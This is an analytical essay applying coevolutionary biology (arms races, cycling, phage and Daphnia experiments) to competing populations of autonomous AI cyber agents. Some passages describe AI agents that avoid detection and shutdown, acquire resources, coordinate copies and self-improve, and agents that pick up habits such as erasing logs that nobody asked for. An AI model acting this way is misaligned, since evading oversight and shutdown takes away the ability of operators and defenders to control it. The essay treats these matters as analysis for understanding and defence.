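# What coevolutionary biology predicts about competing populations of autonomous cyber agents

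## Coevolution, and what counts as a population of cyber agents

Coevolution is the process in which two or more populations evolve in response to one another. Orchids with long nectar spurs give an advantage to moths with long tongues, and the moths' longer tongues then give an advantage to orchids with still longer spurs. Biologists call this antagonistic coevolution when the two sides have opposed interests, as a virus and the bacterium it infects do. The logic of coevolution does not depend on genes, so it can also apply to the AI systems that now attack and defend computer networks with little human direction. People revise both the attackers and the defenders, keeping the versions that work and dropping the ones that fail. The two sides may therefore shape each other much as parasites and hosts do, and may produce behaviour that no designer or operator specified or wanted.

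Coevolution requires each population to change in response to the other. In *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?*, a review of laboratory work on phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, Dennehy (2012) classifies a response by the hosts alone as evolution, not coevolution. Much of everyday computer security doesn't meet this requirement. When a company patches its servers against a worm, the company has adapted, but the worm's code hasn't changed. The change becomes reciprocal only when somebody rewrites the worm to get around the patch.

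### Escalation, cycling and diversification

In escalation, which biologists call arms race dynamics, both sides gain ever stronger or broader attack and resistance over time. Camellias and the weevils that feed on them are an example. The weevil bores through the wall of the fruit with its snout, so a longer snout helps the weevil, a thicker wall helps the plant, and the difference between the two decides which wins. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) lists three ways the escalation can end: the two sides can settle at a balance, one species can die out, or the burden of an extreme trait can grow until both sides evolve less extreme traits. Poisonous newts and the garter snakes that eat them may be doing the last of these in some places, since the strength of the poison and the snakes' resistance to it no longer match there.

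In cycling, types instead rise and fall in turn because being common is a disadvantage. Biologists call this fluctuating selection dynamics. Parasitic flatworms infect the freshwater snail *Potamopyrgus antipodarum*, but a worm that can infect one genetic type of snail may be unable to infect another. When one type of snail becomes common, the worms that can infect it find more hosts and multiply. That type then declines, and a rare type that those worms cannot infect takes its place. Worms that can infect the new common type then multiply, and the cycle repeats. Over many cycles, neither the snails' defenses nor the worms' ability to infect them improves.

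The third pattern is diversification, in which one population splits into several lasting types. Dennehy describes an experiment by Marston and colleagues, who kept the bacterium *Synechococcus* and one of its phages together in culture for six months. The two went through at least four rounds of adaptation and counter-adaptation. At the end, the experimenters could distinguish 4 to 13 types of phage by the bacteria they infected, and 4 to 11 new types of bacteria by the phages they resisted. Six months is too short to show whether all of these types would have lasted.

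One pair of species can show more than one pattern. Wild flax and the rust fungus that attacks it appear to escalate when biologists compare populations across a wide region, and to cycle when they follow a single population for a few years. Brockhurst and colleagues also describe a "chase", in which the victim can change in many directions and the exploiter follows. Two populations of the same species may then diverge, as lodgepole pines and the crossbills that eat their seeds have in the shapes of their cones and bills. A chase can therefore lead to diversification between places, though not within one.

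### The Red Queen and the arms race

Much of this literature goes under the name of the Red Queen, a term that has come to mean several things. In 1973 the American evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen published "A New Evolutionary Law", which used data on the lifespans of 25,000 groups of organisms, according to Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*. Van Valen found that old groups go extinct at the same rate as young ones. If N₀ related groups start out together and the extinction rate is δ, about N₀e^(−δt) of them remain after a time t. Van Valen later qualified this result in *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves*, saying that the rate is constant within a set of ecologically similar groups but differs between sets.

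This was a puzzle, because lineages that have had longer to adapt ought to be less likely to go extinct. Van Valen proposed that species must adapt mostly to other species, which are adapting too. Each gain by one is a loss to the others, so on average no species gets ahead. The name comes from the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can to stay where she is. The fossil evidence for a constant extinction rate has since been disputed, as Brockhurst and colleagues note, but biologists still use Van Valen's explanation.

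Van Valen's hypothesis was about whole communities, competitors included, over millions of years. Biologists today mostly use "Red Queen" for two populations that keep evolving against each other over generations. As *How long do Red Queen dynamics survive under genetic drift?* points out, they use it for both escalation and cycling, so readers can't tell from the term "Red Queen dynamics" alone which of the two a paper is reporting.

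The idea of an arms race has a clearer origin. In *Arms races between and within species* (1979), Dawkins and Krebs described how an adaptation in one lineage changes the selection on another, which then evolves a counter-adaptation. If this continues back and forth, runaway escalation may follow. They also asked which side should be ahead, and proposed the "life-dinner principle": the rabbit runs for its life and the fox only for its dinner. A fox that loses a race may still breed but a rabbit that loses will not, so selection should be stronger on rabbits and keep them ahead.

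It took 45 years for someone to check this properly. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, built a model in which each predator attacks a times per unit of time and succeeds in a share p of attacks. There are Nₓ prey and Nᵧ predators, which die of other causes at rates μₓ and μᵧ, and b measures how sharply failed hunts raise a predator's risk of death. Selection is stronger on the prey only if

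b < (ap)² × (Nᵧ/Nₓ) × (μᵧ/μₓ).

If there is one attack per unit of time, half of attacks succeed, and death rates from other causes are equal, the principle holds for any b below 0.25 when predators and prey are equally numerous. With ten prey to each predator, b must be below 0.025. Prey usually outnumber predators, often by a lot, so a rabbit may seldom meet a fox while the fox meets rabbits all the time. McLean and colleagues conclude that the principle is true "all else being equal", but that other factors are seldom equal.

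The life-dinner principle needs the same caution when applied to networks. Selection on attackers and defenders depends on how often they meet (the encounter rate), as well as on how much each loses by failing. If most defended networks never meet a given kind of attacker, there is little pressure on them to resist it, whereas the attacker meets some defence at every attempt. Defence therefore may not evolve faster, even though a failed defence can lose the defender everything and a failed attack loses the attacker only one attempt.

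### Telling escalation from cycling

An observer cannot tell which pattern is at work just from seeing both sides change. To find out, biologists use a time-shift test, which pits one side against opponents from its past, present and future. *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* (Penczykowski, Laine and Koskella, 2015) describes how experimenters revive old hosts or parasites from seeds, eggs, spores or frozen samples and expose organisms from one time to organisms from another.

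The figures below are invented. Each is the percentage of attacks that succeed when attackers face defenders from earlier or later rounds of the same contest, averaged over many starting rounds.

| Defenders come from | 40 rounds earlier | 20 earlier | 5 earlier | same round | 5 later | 20 later | 40 later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | 95 | 85 | 72 | 68 | 62 | 45 | 25 |
| Cycling | 68 | 32 | 75 | 68 | 50 | 32 | 68 |

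Under escalation, the attackers beat old defenders easily and do worse and worse against later ones. Under cycling, their success goes up and down because defenders from 40 rounds ago are much like today's.

The cycling row follows a formula from Gandon, Buckling and colleagues, in *Host–parasite coevolution and patterns of adaptation across time and space*. They treat the simplest case, with two types on each side whose shares rise and fall as waves. Leaving aside a correction for samples pooled over several rounds, the attackers' average success is

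½ + AA′cos(C − 2πD/T),

where D is the number of rounds by which the attackers come later than the defenders, T the length of a cycle, A and A′ the size of the swings on each side, and C the attackers' lag behind the defenders. The table uses a cycle of 40 rounds, a lag of an eighth of a cycle and the largest possible swings.

Gandon and colleagues warn that short time shifts cannot distinguish the two patterns. The three middle columns show this, since success falls from left to right in both rows. Sampling at regular intervals can also mislead. Someone who tested the cycling population only every 40 rounds would get 68 all three times, and might well conclude that nothing was evolving.

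The test should be easier with software than with snails, because a saved copy of an agent does not decay. But it requires the whole agent and the old network software it ran against, so it cannot be run if a provider has withdrawn the agent's model. The result matters in practice because an old attack is worthless after real escalation, whereas under cycling it becomes useful again once defenders have dropped the matching defence.

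### What cyber agents can do in late 2026

A cyber agent is an AI system that carries out many-step attack or defence on computer networks with little human direction. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a March 2026 report by Ee, Rosen and colleagues, defines a more demanding class, HACCAs, as systems that can run multi-stage campaigns on their own at the level of today's top criminal hacking groups or state-affiliated attackers. The report puts that level at roughly what ten experienced hackers could do in several months with up to a million dollars. It also names five things such a system would have to do to keep going: set up its own infrastructure, coordinate its copies, obtain money and computing power, avoid detection and shutdown, and improve itself. In evolutionary terms, these are close to what a population needs to reproduce without an operator.

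Agents that fall short of that standard have been operating for some time. In September 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, detected an espionage campaign, probably by a Chinese state-sponsored group, against about 30 organisations. AI agents carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

Evaluators measure this ability by how long a task would take a human expert, and report the length at which an agent succeeds half the time. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, put the best agents of February 2026 at 6 hours 34 minutes for software engineering, up from 11 minutes in June 2024, doubling about every seven months. The UK's AI Security Institute found 1 hour 20 minutes for cyber tasks in about mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months. If these trends continue, the best agents would reach nearly 18 hours for software and nearly 6 for cyber tasks by December 2026.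 The software figure fits what people now see, as the strongest models often finish jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Human intruders take about 48 minutes on average to move from the first machine they break into to a second, about 11 hours to try to take control of the central system that manages accounts, and about three days to get data out. Whole campaigns last months or years. But a task horizon describes the length of task that one agent completes half the time, and an operator can run hundreds of agents and keep whichever succeeds. At 80 per cent reliability, the horizon shrank from 6 hours 34 minutes to 55 minutes, a drop that matters much less to an operator with a thousand attempts than to one with a single chance.

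### What an agent would pass on

Such agents form a population that can evolve by natural selection only if they meet certain conditions. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) gives three: individuals must differ, the differences must affect how many successors they leave, and the successors must resemble their parents in this respect. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) calls this formulation perhaps the most commonly cited and offers two reformulations. Lewontin stressed that the argument requires little else. It specifies no mechanism of inheritance, so cultural transmission is enough, and it doesn't require scarce resources. If two bacterial strains grow in unlimited broth, the one that divides faster will take over.

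Natural selection does not require life. Lewontin reports experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues, who let RNA molecules copy themselves in a test tube using an enzyme. Copying errors produced variants, and some of these spread. One resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the variant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. Fitness, the number of successors a type leaves, therefore depends on the environment, so the ability to evade monitoring gives a cyber agent no advantage on a network that nobody monitors.

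A large population of cyber agents can have little variation. A thousand agents that run on one model have identical weights, the numerical values set by training. If they also share a prompt, the written instructions they start from, they are clones. Variation comes from edits to prompts, from the tools each agent can use, such as scanners and attack programs, and from the notes an agent stores as it works. Changing the weights is slow and expensive, while editing a prompt takes a minute.

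Weights, prompts, tools and notes can all pass to a successor. Copies of the first three are exact unless somebody alters them. Notes differ because an agent that starts with its predecessor's files inherits what the predecessor learned, which animals cannot do through their genes. Lewontin's conditions still allow this kind of inheritance.

For now, agents reproduce largely through people. A criminal group that tries twenty prompts and keeps the three that made money causes unequal reproduction, as a pigeon breeder does. Whether agents might also spread through their own success, without anyone choosing them, is disputed. In both cases, the condition most likely to fail is inheritance, which requires a parent's success to carry over to its copies. If an operator copies an agent that did well only because it happened to meet the easiest target, the copies inherit no advantage.

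### Three routes to behaviour nobody intended

Suppose an operator runs a hundred attacking agents, and a month later sixty of them erase the logs on every machine they enter, though nobody told them to.

Selection could have produced the log-erasing habit. Perhaps five agents erased logs from the first day because of a quirk in their prompts, defenders found and removed the others faster, and the operator replaced the losses with copies of the survivors. The mix of agents would then have changed without any agent changing its behavior. Alternatively, each agent could have learned the habit on its own, by losing access a few times and writing itself a note that the logs had given it away. Or one agent could have discovered the trick and recorded it in a shared file that the rest read.

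Selection, learning and communication could each produce the same count of sixty, so telling them apart takes other evidence. If selection was the cause, the sixty should descend from the five, and copying records would show whether they do. If the agents learned the habit, it should be stored in their notes, so wiping the notes and restarting the agents should remove it, and it should then return one agent at a time. If the habit spread by communication, it should have appeared among the agents that read the shared file, perhaps within hours and without any agents being copied, and closing the file should stop the spread. Training counts as learning when a developer adjusts one model's weights by trial and error, and as selection when a developer trains ten models and releases the best.

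Real cases will be messier, because a lesson that one agent learned becomes an inherited trait as soon as someone copies the agent along with its notes. Tips in a shared file can also be under selection themselves, since some are easier to repeat than others, and a tip that spreads well may harm the agents that hold it. Lewontin describes a mutant of the fungus *Aspergillus* in which abnormal particles inside the cell displace the normal ones, although a fungus left with only the abnormal kind dies. A tip could likewise spread through a population of agents while getting those that follow it shut down, and somebody who counted only agents would see the losses but not their cause.

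## Bacteria and phage in the laboratory: escalation that slows down

Bacteria and phages meet Lewontin's three conditions, and nobody disputes what counts as inheritance in them. They reproduce fast enough for an experimenter to follow hundreds of generations in a few months. Both survive freezing, which makes time-shift tests easy. Much of what biologists know about how escalation starts and why it slows comes from laboratory cultures of the two.

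### Contests that ended after one round

Early experiments suggested that coevolution between bacteria and phages soon stops. Most of them used *E. coli* B, a laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. In each cycle of coevolution, the bacteria evolve resistance and the phages then evolve a way around it. According to *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* (Koskella and Brockhurst, 2014), these contests lasted between half a cycle and one and a half cycles. Each contest ended when a resistant bacterium appeared that the phages could not overcome.

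The biologists Richard Lenski and Bruce Levin explained this by an asymmetry. A phage infects a cell by attaching to a particular molecule on its surface, called a receptor. Many different mutations can make a bacterium resistant by altering or removing the receptor, but very few mutations in the phage allow it to bind to the altered receptor or to a different one. Dennehy reports their estimate that, in a 15-millilitre culture holding a million phages per millilitre, the whole phage population produces a suitable mutant at a rate of 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The average wait is then 62,500 hours, or a little over seven years.

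A network administrator who switches off a vulnerable service does much the same as a bacterium that loses a receptor, and an attacker who relied on that service has to find another way in. Many bacteria also defend themselves with CRISPR, an immune system that stores short pieces of phage DNA and uses them to recognise the same phage later. CRISPR needs a specific match, so the phage can escape by changing the matching stretch of its own DNA. Koskella and Brockhurst note that this reverses the asymmetry in the phage's favour. Antivirus signatures, which identify malicious code by a fixed pattern, have the same weakness. Learning to recognise an attacker therefore probably won't end a contest in one move, though removing the attacker's target may.

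### A contest that kept going

*Pseudomonas fluorescens* SBW25, a bacterium isolated from a sugar beet leaf, and the phage SBW25Φ2 are the most closely studied case of coevolution between a bacterium and a virus. Experimenters usually grow the two together in a small bottle of nutrient broth and move one per cent of the culture into fresh broth every two days, which gives the bacteria about seven and a half generations per transfer. To test for resistance, they streak a colony of bacteria across a line of phage on a plate. If growth stops at the line, the bacteria are susceptible.

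In 2002 Buckling and Rainey reported that this pair escalates. As Dennehy summarises their result, the bacteria came to resist a wider range of phages over time, and the phages came to infect a wider range of bacteria. During the first 200 to 250 generations, this happened through alternating selective sweeps, in which a mutation spreads until the whole population carries it. A resistance mutation swept through the bacteria, then a mutation that restored infectivity swept through the phages. Escalation was repeatable across replicate populations, but the bacterial populations came to differ in the phages they resisted and in the colony shapes that dominated.

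Lenski and Levin's asymmetry exists in this pair too. One mutation can give a bacterium broad resistance, while a phage needs several to gain a broad host range. *Bacteria-phage coevolution and the emergence of generalist pathogens* (2011) used sequence data to show that a broad range requires several different changes to the phage's proteins, which build up only through repeated rounds of selection. It concludes that generalist phages are more likely to emerge from a long contest than from a single jump to a new host. Despite this asymmetry, the contest between SBW25 and its phage has continued for about 450 bacterial generations in the longest experiments. Koskella and Brockhurst suspect that *E. coli* B was an unlucky choice. It had long been kept in laboratories and had defects in the surface molecules to which many phages attach, and its phages had grown on it for so long that they may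 have lost the ability to adapt to anything else.

The generalist phages in these experiments are also generalists only against the descendants of one bacterium. *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics* (Jdeed, Kravchuk and Tikunova, 2025) describes a test in which coevolved SBW25Φ2 phages, all with a broader range than their ancestor, faced 150 other strains of *P. fluorescens* and could infect none of them. By the same reasoning, an attacking agent that has learned to beat every version of one company's defences may be no better than a novice against another company's.

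### Why the escalation slows

The escalation slows over time. Hall, Scanlan and colleagues (2011), in *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection*, followed the same bacterium and phage for longer. They combined resistance tests with sequencing of the gene for the phage's tail fibre, the part that attaches to the host. After about 250 bacterial generations, the bacteria's resistance ranges and the phage's infectivity ranges stopped broadening. Types with different specialities had risen and fallen in turn from the start, and this cycling became more important as the escalation weakened.

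Hall and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a fitness penalty on generalists that grows as their range broadens. They rejected the alternative explanation, that the bacteria and phages had run out of useful mutations, because some populations did contain phages that could infect every bacterium tested, or bacteria that could resist every phage. These types did not take over, so something must have been holding them back. SBW25 becomes resistant by altering surface molecules that it also needs for other purposes, so more resistant cells tend to grow more slowly. Poullain, Gandon and colleagues (2008), in *The Evolution of Specificity in Evolving and Coevolving Antagonistic Interactions*, also found a fitness penalty for broad range in individual phages, though biologists still know little about how it arises.

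An inequality makes the argument more precise. It follows from the kind of model in Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*, where resistant bacteria pay with a lower birth rate and broad-range phages pay by infecting each host less readily. Suppose that a mutant bacterium resists more phages than its neighbours do, and that its birth rate is lower by Δa. Let Y be the density of infected bacteria, which are the source of new phages, and Δβ the amount by which broader resistance lowers the mutant's rate of infection per infected neighbour. If crowding and natural death affect both types equally, the mutant spreads only when

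Y × Δβ > Δa.

Early on, a step towards broader resistance slows a bacterium's growth only slightly, and the inequality holds. Each further step slows growth by more than the last, until the inequality no longer holds. A bacterium then gains nothing by resisting more phages, but it can still gain by resisting different ones, which produces the cycling of specialists seen in snails and flatworms. The breadth of resistance can also rise and fall. Once most bacteria are resistant, infections become rare, Y falls, and bacteria that have lost these growth-slowing defences outgrow the rest until the phages return.

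The evidence that fitness trade-offs cause cycling is mostly correlational in SBW25, where the two increase together. A comparison in a related bacterium, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, is more direct. Jdeed and colleagues report that phages attaching to its pili, the hair-like structures on the cell's surface, produced cycling, while phages attaching to another surface molecule produced escalation. A bacterium can escape the phages that attach to pili by growing fewer pili, but then it swims badly, so broad resistance by that route doesn't last.

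Some experiments have found no loss of fitness from resistance. Populations of *E. coli* that resisted the phage T6 had not regained their sensitivity after 45,000 generations without it, as one would expect if resistance barely reduced their fitness. Dennehy warns, however, that a loss of fitness may not show up in the laboratory. The plant pathogen *Pseudomonas phaseolicola* escapes one of its phages by losing its pili. It grows just as well without them in a flask, but in nature it uses them to cling to leaves.

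### Mixing soil and feeding bacteria

The same bacterium and phage coevolve differently in soil than in broth. Gómez and Buckling (2011), in *Bacteria–phage antagonistic coevolution in soil*, released marked SBW25 and its phage into soil and recovered them later. The bacteria resisted phages from their own time better than past or future phages, which is a sign of cycling. Gómez and Buckling thought that high levels of resistance did not evolve because resistance reduced the bacteria's fitness too much in soil. But bacteria and phages also move around less in soil than in broth, so they meet less often.

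Gómez, Ashby and Buckling (2015), in *Population mixing promotes arms race host–parasite coevolution*, tested the second explanation. They put bacteria and phages into six trays of compost that they left alone, six that they stirred once a day, and six bottles of soil and water that they shook continually. They took samples over 14 days and tested the bacteria against phages sampled at other times. No resistance evolved in the control sets, which had no phages.

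In both the unmixed soil and the soil mixed daily, bacteria were most resistant to phages from their own time, a pattern of cycling. In the shaken bottles, resistance and infectivity both rose steadily, a pattern of escalation. Mixing the soil once a day was evidently not enough to produce escalation. The evidence for escalation is stronger than the evidence for cycling, because both sides changed in the expected direction in the shaken bottles, while the phages' infectivity showed no significant trend in either soil treatment. Fourteen days is also too short to see a type decline and recover, so the evidence for cycling rests on the peak in resistance.

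A simulation produced a similar result for the bacteria. It included some genes that widened an organism's range and another that only changed its speciality, so either pattern could arise. Mixing shifted the bacteria from cycling towards escalation when infection was unlikely. When infection was likely, they escalated with or without mixing, and Gómez and colleagues found no conditions in which mixing had the opposite effect. The simulated phages always gained from a broader range, mixed or not, perhaps because a phage that rarely meets a host needs to be able to infect the one it finds.

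Shaking soil in water also changes other things, including the nutrient supply, so the experimenters added rich broth to trays of soil, again with six replicates per treatment. They still found cycling. This appears to contradict Lopez Pascua and colleagues, who found that nutrients favoured escalation in the same bacterium and phage. They kept six populations in rich liquid medium and six in medium with a tenth of the nutrients for 12 transfers. From each population they took 120 bacteria and 120 phages from six points in time and tested all 14,400 combinations. Five of the six rich populations escalated, compared with two of the six poor ones. In three of the poor populations, breadth rose and fell without a lasting trend, as generalists appeared and were replaced by bacteria or phages with narrower ranges.

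The conflict disappears once the harm resistance does to bacteria is separated from how often they encounter phages. Nutrients make resistance less harmful, because slow growth matters less when food is plentiful. In the liquid medium, they probably also made encounters more frequent by supporting denser populations. In soil, the added broth increased the number of bacteria but reduced the number of phages, so encounters can't have risen as much as they did with shaking. The invented numbers below show how this can work, assuming that each of four steps towards broader resistance brings the same benefit but does more harm than the one before.

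| Conditions | Gain from each step | Costs of the four steps | Steps that pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmixed soil | 0.10 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.11, 0.18 | 2 |
| Soil and water, shaken | 0.20 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.11, 0.18 | 4 |
| Soil with added nutrients | 0.07 | 0.01, 0.025, 0.055, 0.09 | 3 |
| Rich liquid medium | 0.12 | 0.01, 0.025, 0.055, 0.09 | 4 |

Escalation continues through all four steps in the shaken bottles and in the rich medium. It goes one step further in soil with added nutrients than in plain soil, but still stops. This fits Gómez and colleagues' observation that the added broth raised average resistance without changing the pattern.

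The full model of Lopez Pascua and colleagues allows more outcomes than these. With very high costs, neither side evolves much breadth. As costs fall, the populations first settle at an intermediate breadth or split into several coexisting types, then breadth begins to cycle, and finally both sides evolve maximum breadth. Increasing population size instead of lowering costs gives the same sequence. Diversification may therefore occur in a range of conditions next to the range that produces cycling, although it did not appear in their cultures.

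Their experiment also shows that a test can easily miss the pattern. An earlier study of the same 12 populations pitted whole samples against each other and detected only that nutrients sped up escalation. A mixed sample of phages looks like a generalist if it contains a few generalists, even when most are narrow specialists. The experimenters saw the cycling only when they tested phages and bacteria one by one. A test that checks only whether at least one cyber agent in a pool gets in will have the same problem.

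### Sudden change and extinction

Both of those nutrient experiments held conditions steady after the start, which real environments rarely do. Harrison, Laine and colleagues (2013), in *Rapidly fluctuating environments constrain coevolutionary arms races by impeding selective sweeps*, switched populations of SBW25 and its phage between full-strength broth and broth at a tenth of the strength. Populations switched at every transfer, every second transfer or every fourth, while a control group stayed in broth of average strength for all 16 transfers. Compared with the control group, resistance evolved more slowly under the fastest switching and faster under the slowest.

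To find out why, Harrison and colleagues timed selective sweeps. They mixed two forms of the bacterium that differed only in a colour marker and waited until one form made up more than 99 per cent of the population, which indicated that it had spread by carrying a useful mutation. This took three and a half transfers on average in rich broth with phages present, but did not happen within ten transfers in poor broth. A population that returns to poor broth at every other transfer therefore loses the conditions that favour a resistance mutation before the mutation has spread, while four transfers in rich broth are just about enough. Harrison and colleagues showed that rapid change slows escalation. They did not test whether it also causes cycling, because they studied only the early phase, in which this pair normally escalates.

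Escalation and cycling both require that the two sides survive. Wright, Brockhurst and Harrison (2016), in *Ecological conditions determine extinction risk in co-evolving bacteria-phage populations*, found that mixing and poor nutrition each made SBW25's phage more likely to die out. So mixing, which drives escalation, can also end it if the bacteria evolve resistance under frequent attack and the phages fail to match it in time.

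Escalation also depends on how many kinds of opponent a population faces, but not in a consistent direction. In *P. aeruginosa*, exposure to five phages at once turned cycling into escalation, apparently because together they selected more strongly for resistant bacteria. By contrast, Castledine, Sierocinski and colleagues (2022), in *Greater Phage Genotypic Diversity Constrains Arms-Race Coevolution*, found less escalation when SBW25 faced two genetic types of its phage instead of one. Resisting both at once may have reduced the bacteria's fitness too much.

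### Does generality cost software anything?

These experiments suggest that cyber attackers and defenders should both keep widening the range of opponents they can beat if they meet often and doing so has little downside. Otherwise, particular methods should become common and then rare again. Dividing a network into separate zones would favour this cycling by making encounters less frequent, much as leaving soil unstirred does for bacteria and phage. Escalation should also slow down if each addition has a bigger downside than the last.

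The experiment by Harrison and colleagues suggests that the prediction depends on how quickly improvements spread relative to how quickly conditions change, as well as on reciprocal change and inheritance. If a company replaces part of its software every month, and a good defence takes six months to reach all its machines, the defence may be obsolete before it has spread. An attacker who can copy a successful agent overnight avoids this problem, so rapid change would hold back whichever side spreads its improvements more slowly.

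The comparison is weakest in assuming that new abilities carry a penalty. Resistance reduces a bacterium's fitness in every generation, because it alters a molecule that has other functions. An attack program that an agent isn't using takes up negligible storage and does not make the agent's other programs any worse. A better underlying model may even improve an agent at dozens of kinds of attack. If so, Δa is close to zero for the attacker, and the mechanism that slowed SBW25 and its phage would not slow attackers. They would keep broadening their range of attacks until they ran short of new weaknesses to exploit.

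Still, a wide range of methods may have drawbacks for an attacker in use. An agent that tries 40 methods on a network gives defenders many more chances to notice it than one that tries a single method. More tools and longer instructions also require more computing for each decision and create more opportunities to choose badly, and someone has to keep the tools working as their targets change.

Defenders clearly give something up when they add protections. Switching off a service takes it away from its users, much as losing pili takes away a bacterium's ability to swim, and every new detection rule brings false alarms that someone must check. This suggests that defenders reach a limit and begin to swap one protection for another, while attackers keep adding to their range of targets. In the simulation by Gómez and colleagues, the bacteria cycled under some conditions but the phages never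 did.

Developers could measure directly what an agent loses by being a generalist. They could give a specialist agent and a generalist agent the same computing budget, set both against a defence that either can beat, and record how often each gets in and how long it stays. The network would need working monitoring and people who respond to alarms. Without them, a noisy generalist would seem to be at no disadvantage, just as *P. phaseolicola* seems unharmed by losing its pili when it grows in a flask.

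## Water fleas and their parasite: cycling recorded in pond mud

In the laboratory, SBW25 and its phage escalated first and cycled later. A much longer record of two natural populations, preserved in a Belgian pond, points to cycling. The hosts are water fleas of the species *Daphnia magna*, small crustaceans that filter food from the water and swallow spores of the bacterium *Pasteuria ramosa* with it. Infection sterilizes them and eventually kills them. Both species leave dormant stages that sink into the mud and survive there for decades. Each layer of mud therefore contains hosts and parasites from the same few years, and biologists can revive both for a time-shift test.

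### Hosts and parasites from the same core

For *Host–parasite 'Red Queen' dynamics archived in pond sediment* (2007), Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues took one core of mud from the pond in 2002 and another in 2006. They worked with layers two centimetres thick, each covering about two to four years. The deepest layer was roughly 29 to 39 years old. These dates are approximate because the researchers assumed that mud settled at a constant rate.

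The experimenters hatched *Daphnia* from each layer and exposed them to parasites from the layer below, the same layer and the layer above. From the first core they used three *Daphnia* clones and, in most layers, three parasite isolates. From the second they used up to eight clones but only one isolate per layer. They grew all the spores in a living host before the test so that older spores would not be at a disadvantage from their longer dormancy.

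On average, parasites from the same layer as the *Daphnia* infected 65 per cent of them, compared with 55 per cent for older parasites from the layer below and 57 per cent for later parasites from the layer above. The later parasites did worse than those from the hosts' own layer, apparently because they had lost some of their ability to infect earlier hosts as they adapted to new ones. Under escalation they should have done best, as SBW25's phages did early in their contest.

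The averages are more convincing than some of the individual comparisons. Contemporary parasites did better than older ones in 10 of 13 layers and better than later ones in 11, but the overall effect barely reached statistical significance. The effect was clear in the first core but absent in the second. Decaestecker and colleagues suspect that one isolate was too few to represent a layer, since isolates varied widely. Two short studies also found no effect. A one-year test on *Daphnia* at another site showed no sign of coevolution, and *Do biological control agents adapt to local pest genotypes?* reports no reciprocal adaptation in a related parasite over a summer, which allowed at most six generations.

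The peak at the hosts' own time also limits how far the parasites can have lagged behind. In the two-type model of Gandon and colleagues, it appears only if

C/π < D/T < 1 − C/π,

where C is again the parasites' lag, D the time shift and T the length of a cycle. If the lag is an eighth of a cycle, C is π/4, and the shift between layers must be between a quarter and three quarters of a cycle. No shift will produce the peak once the lag reaches a quarter of a cycle. Gandon and colleagues infer that *Pasteuria* evolves faster than *Daphnia*, because of stronger selection, shorter generations or more genetic variation.

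Each layer of mud mixes 10 to 20 generations of *Daphnia*, which makes the results harder to interpret. In simulations by Decaestecker and colleagues, parasites from slightly later than the hosts did best when each sample came from a single generation, but parasites from the same time as the hosts did best when each sample covered 11 generations. Gandon and colleagues think that mixing only reduces the differences between parasites from different times, and that the peak moved because the simulations with more mixing also used longer time shifts between hosts and parasites.

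Over the whole record, the parasites became more harmful, with later ones producing more spores in each host and reducing its reproduction more. They did not become better at infecting the hosts of their own time. Ability to infect could thus cycle while harm increased steadily, perhaps because different genes control the two.

### Matching alleles and gene-for-gene

To infect a *Daphnia*, a spore must first attach to its gut wall, which it fails to do in resistant animals. In *The genetic basis of resistance and matching-allele interactions of a host-parasite system*, Bento, Routtu and colleagues (2017) traced resistance to one strain of *Pasteuria* to a single region of the host's DNA. The susceptible version of this region contains a group of genes for enzymes that add sugars to other molecules, and the resistant version lacks these genes. Some *Daphnia* resist several strains, but no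 one has found a type that resists them all.

Selection on such differences can be very fast. Dexter, Angst and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid evolution of a large structural polymorphism during a bacterial epidemic*, studied a Swiss lake where *Pasteuria* infects at least nine in ten *Daphnia* at the height of an epidemic. In one season, a version of a chromosome segment that makes its carriers susceptible to a common local strain fell from over a third of all copies to 1.6 per cent. Susceptible animals return every spring, and Dexter and colleagues do not know why. Sexual reproduction may recreate them, or resistance may be a disadvantage while the parasite is rare. The yearly swing could occur even if the parasite never changed, so it is weaker evidence of coevolution than the Belgian cores.

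Biologists use two models of which parasites can infect which hosts. In the matching-alleles model, a parasite infects only the host type that it matches. In the gene-for-gene model, which the plant pathologist Harold Flor developed from flax and its rust fungus, some parasites can infect more host types than others. With two types on each side, the models differ in only one combination, because the second parasite can infect the first host in the gene-for-gene model but not in the matching-alleles model.

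| Model | Parasite | First host | Second host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching alleles | Type A | infects | fails |
| Matching alleles | Type B | fails | infects |
| Gene-for-gene | Narrow range | infects | fails |
| Gene-for-gene | Broad range | infects | infects |

In the gene-for-gene rows, the first host is susceptible and the second is resistant. If a broad range has no drawback for the parasite, the broad-range parasite takes over and cycling stops. *Infection genetics* (Agrawal and Lively, 2002) explains that cycling requires drawbacks to both resistance in hosts and broad range in parasites. Once broad-range parasites are common, resistance no longer protects hosts but still burdens them, so susceptible hosts increase. Narrow-range parasites can infect those hosts without the burden of a broad range, so they increase next. Resistance then becomes useful again, resistant hosts spread,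 and broad-range parasites follow.

Agrawal and Lively also simulated cases between the two models by letting the broad-range parasite infect susceptible hosts with only partial success. Even a slight reduction in that success produced cycling without any other burden on either side. At half of full success, the swings were slightly larger than under pure matching. Real hosts and parasites therefore need not match perfectly to cycle. Cycling also depends on the number of genes involved. Engelstadter (2015) found that if one host gene governs resistance, only versions of the matching-alleles model keep cycling, whereas with two genes many other models do.

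### A cycle worked through

Suppose that hosts and parasites each come in two types, A and B, and that a parasite infects only hosts of its own type. Let h be the share of type A among the hosts and p its share among the parasites. Their fitnesses are:

- host A: 1 − 0.5p
- host B: 1 − 0.5(1 − p)
- parasite A: 1 + 0.5h
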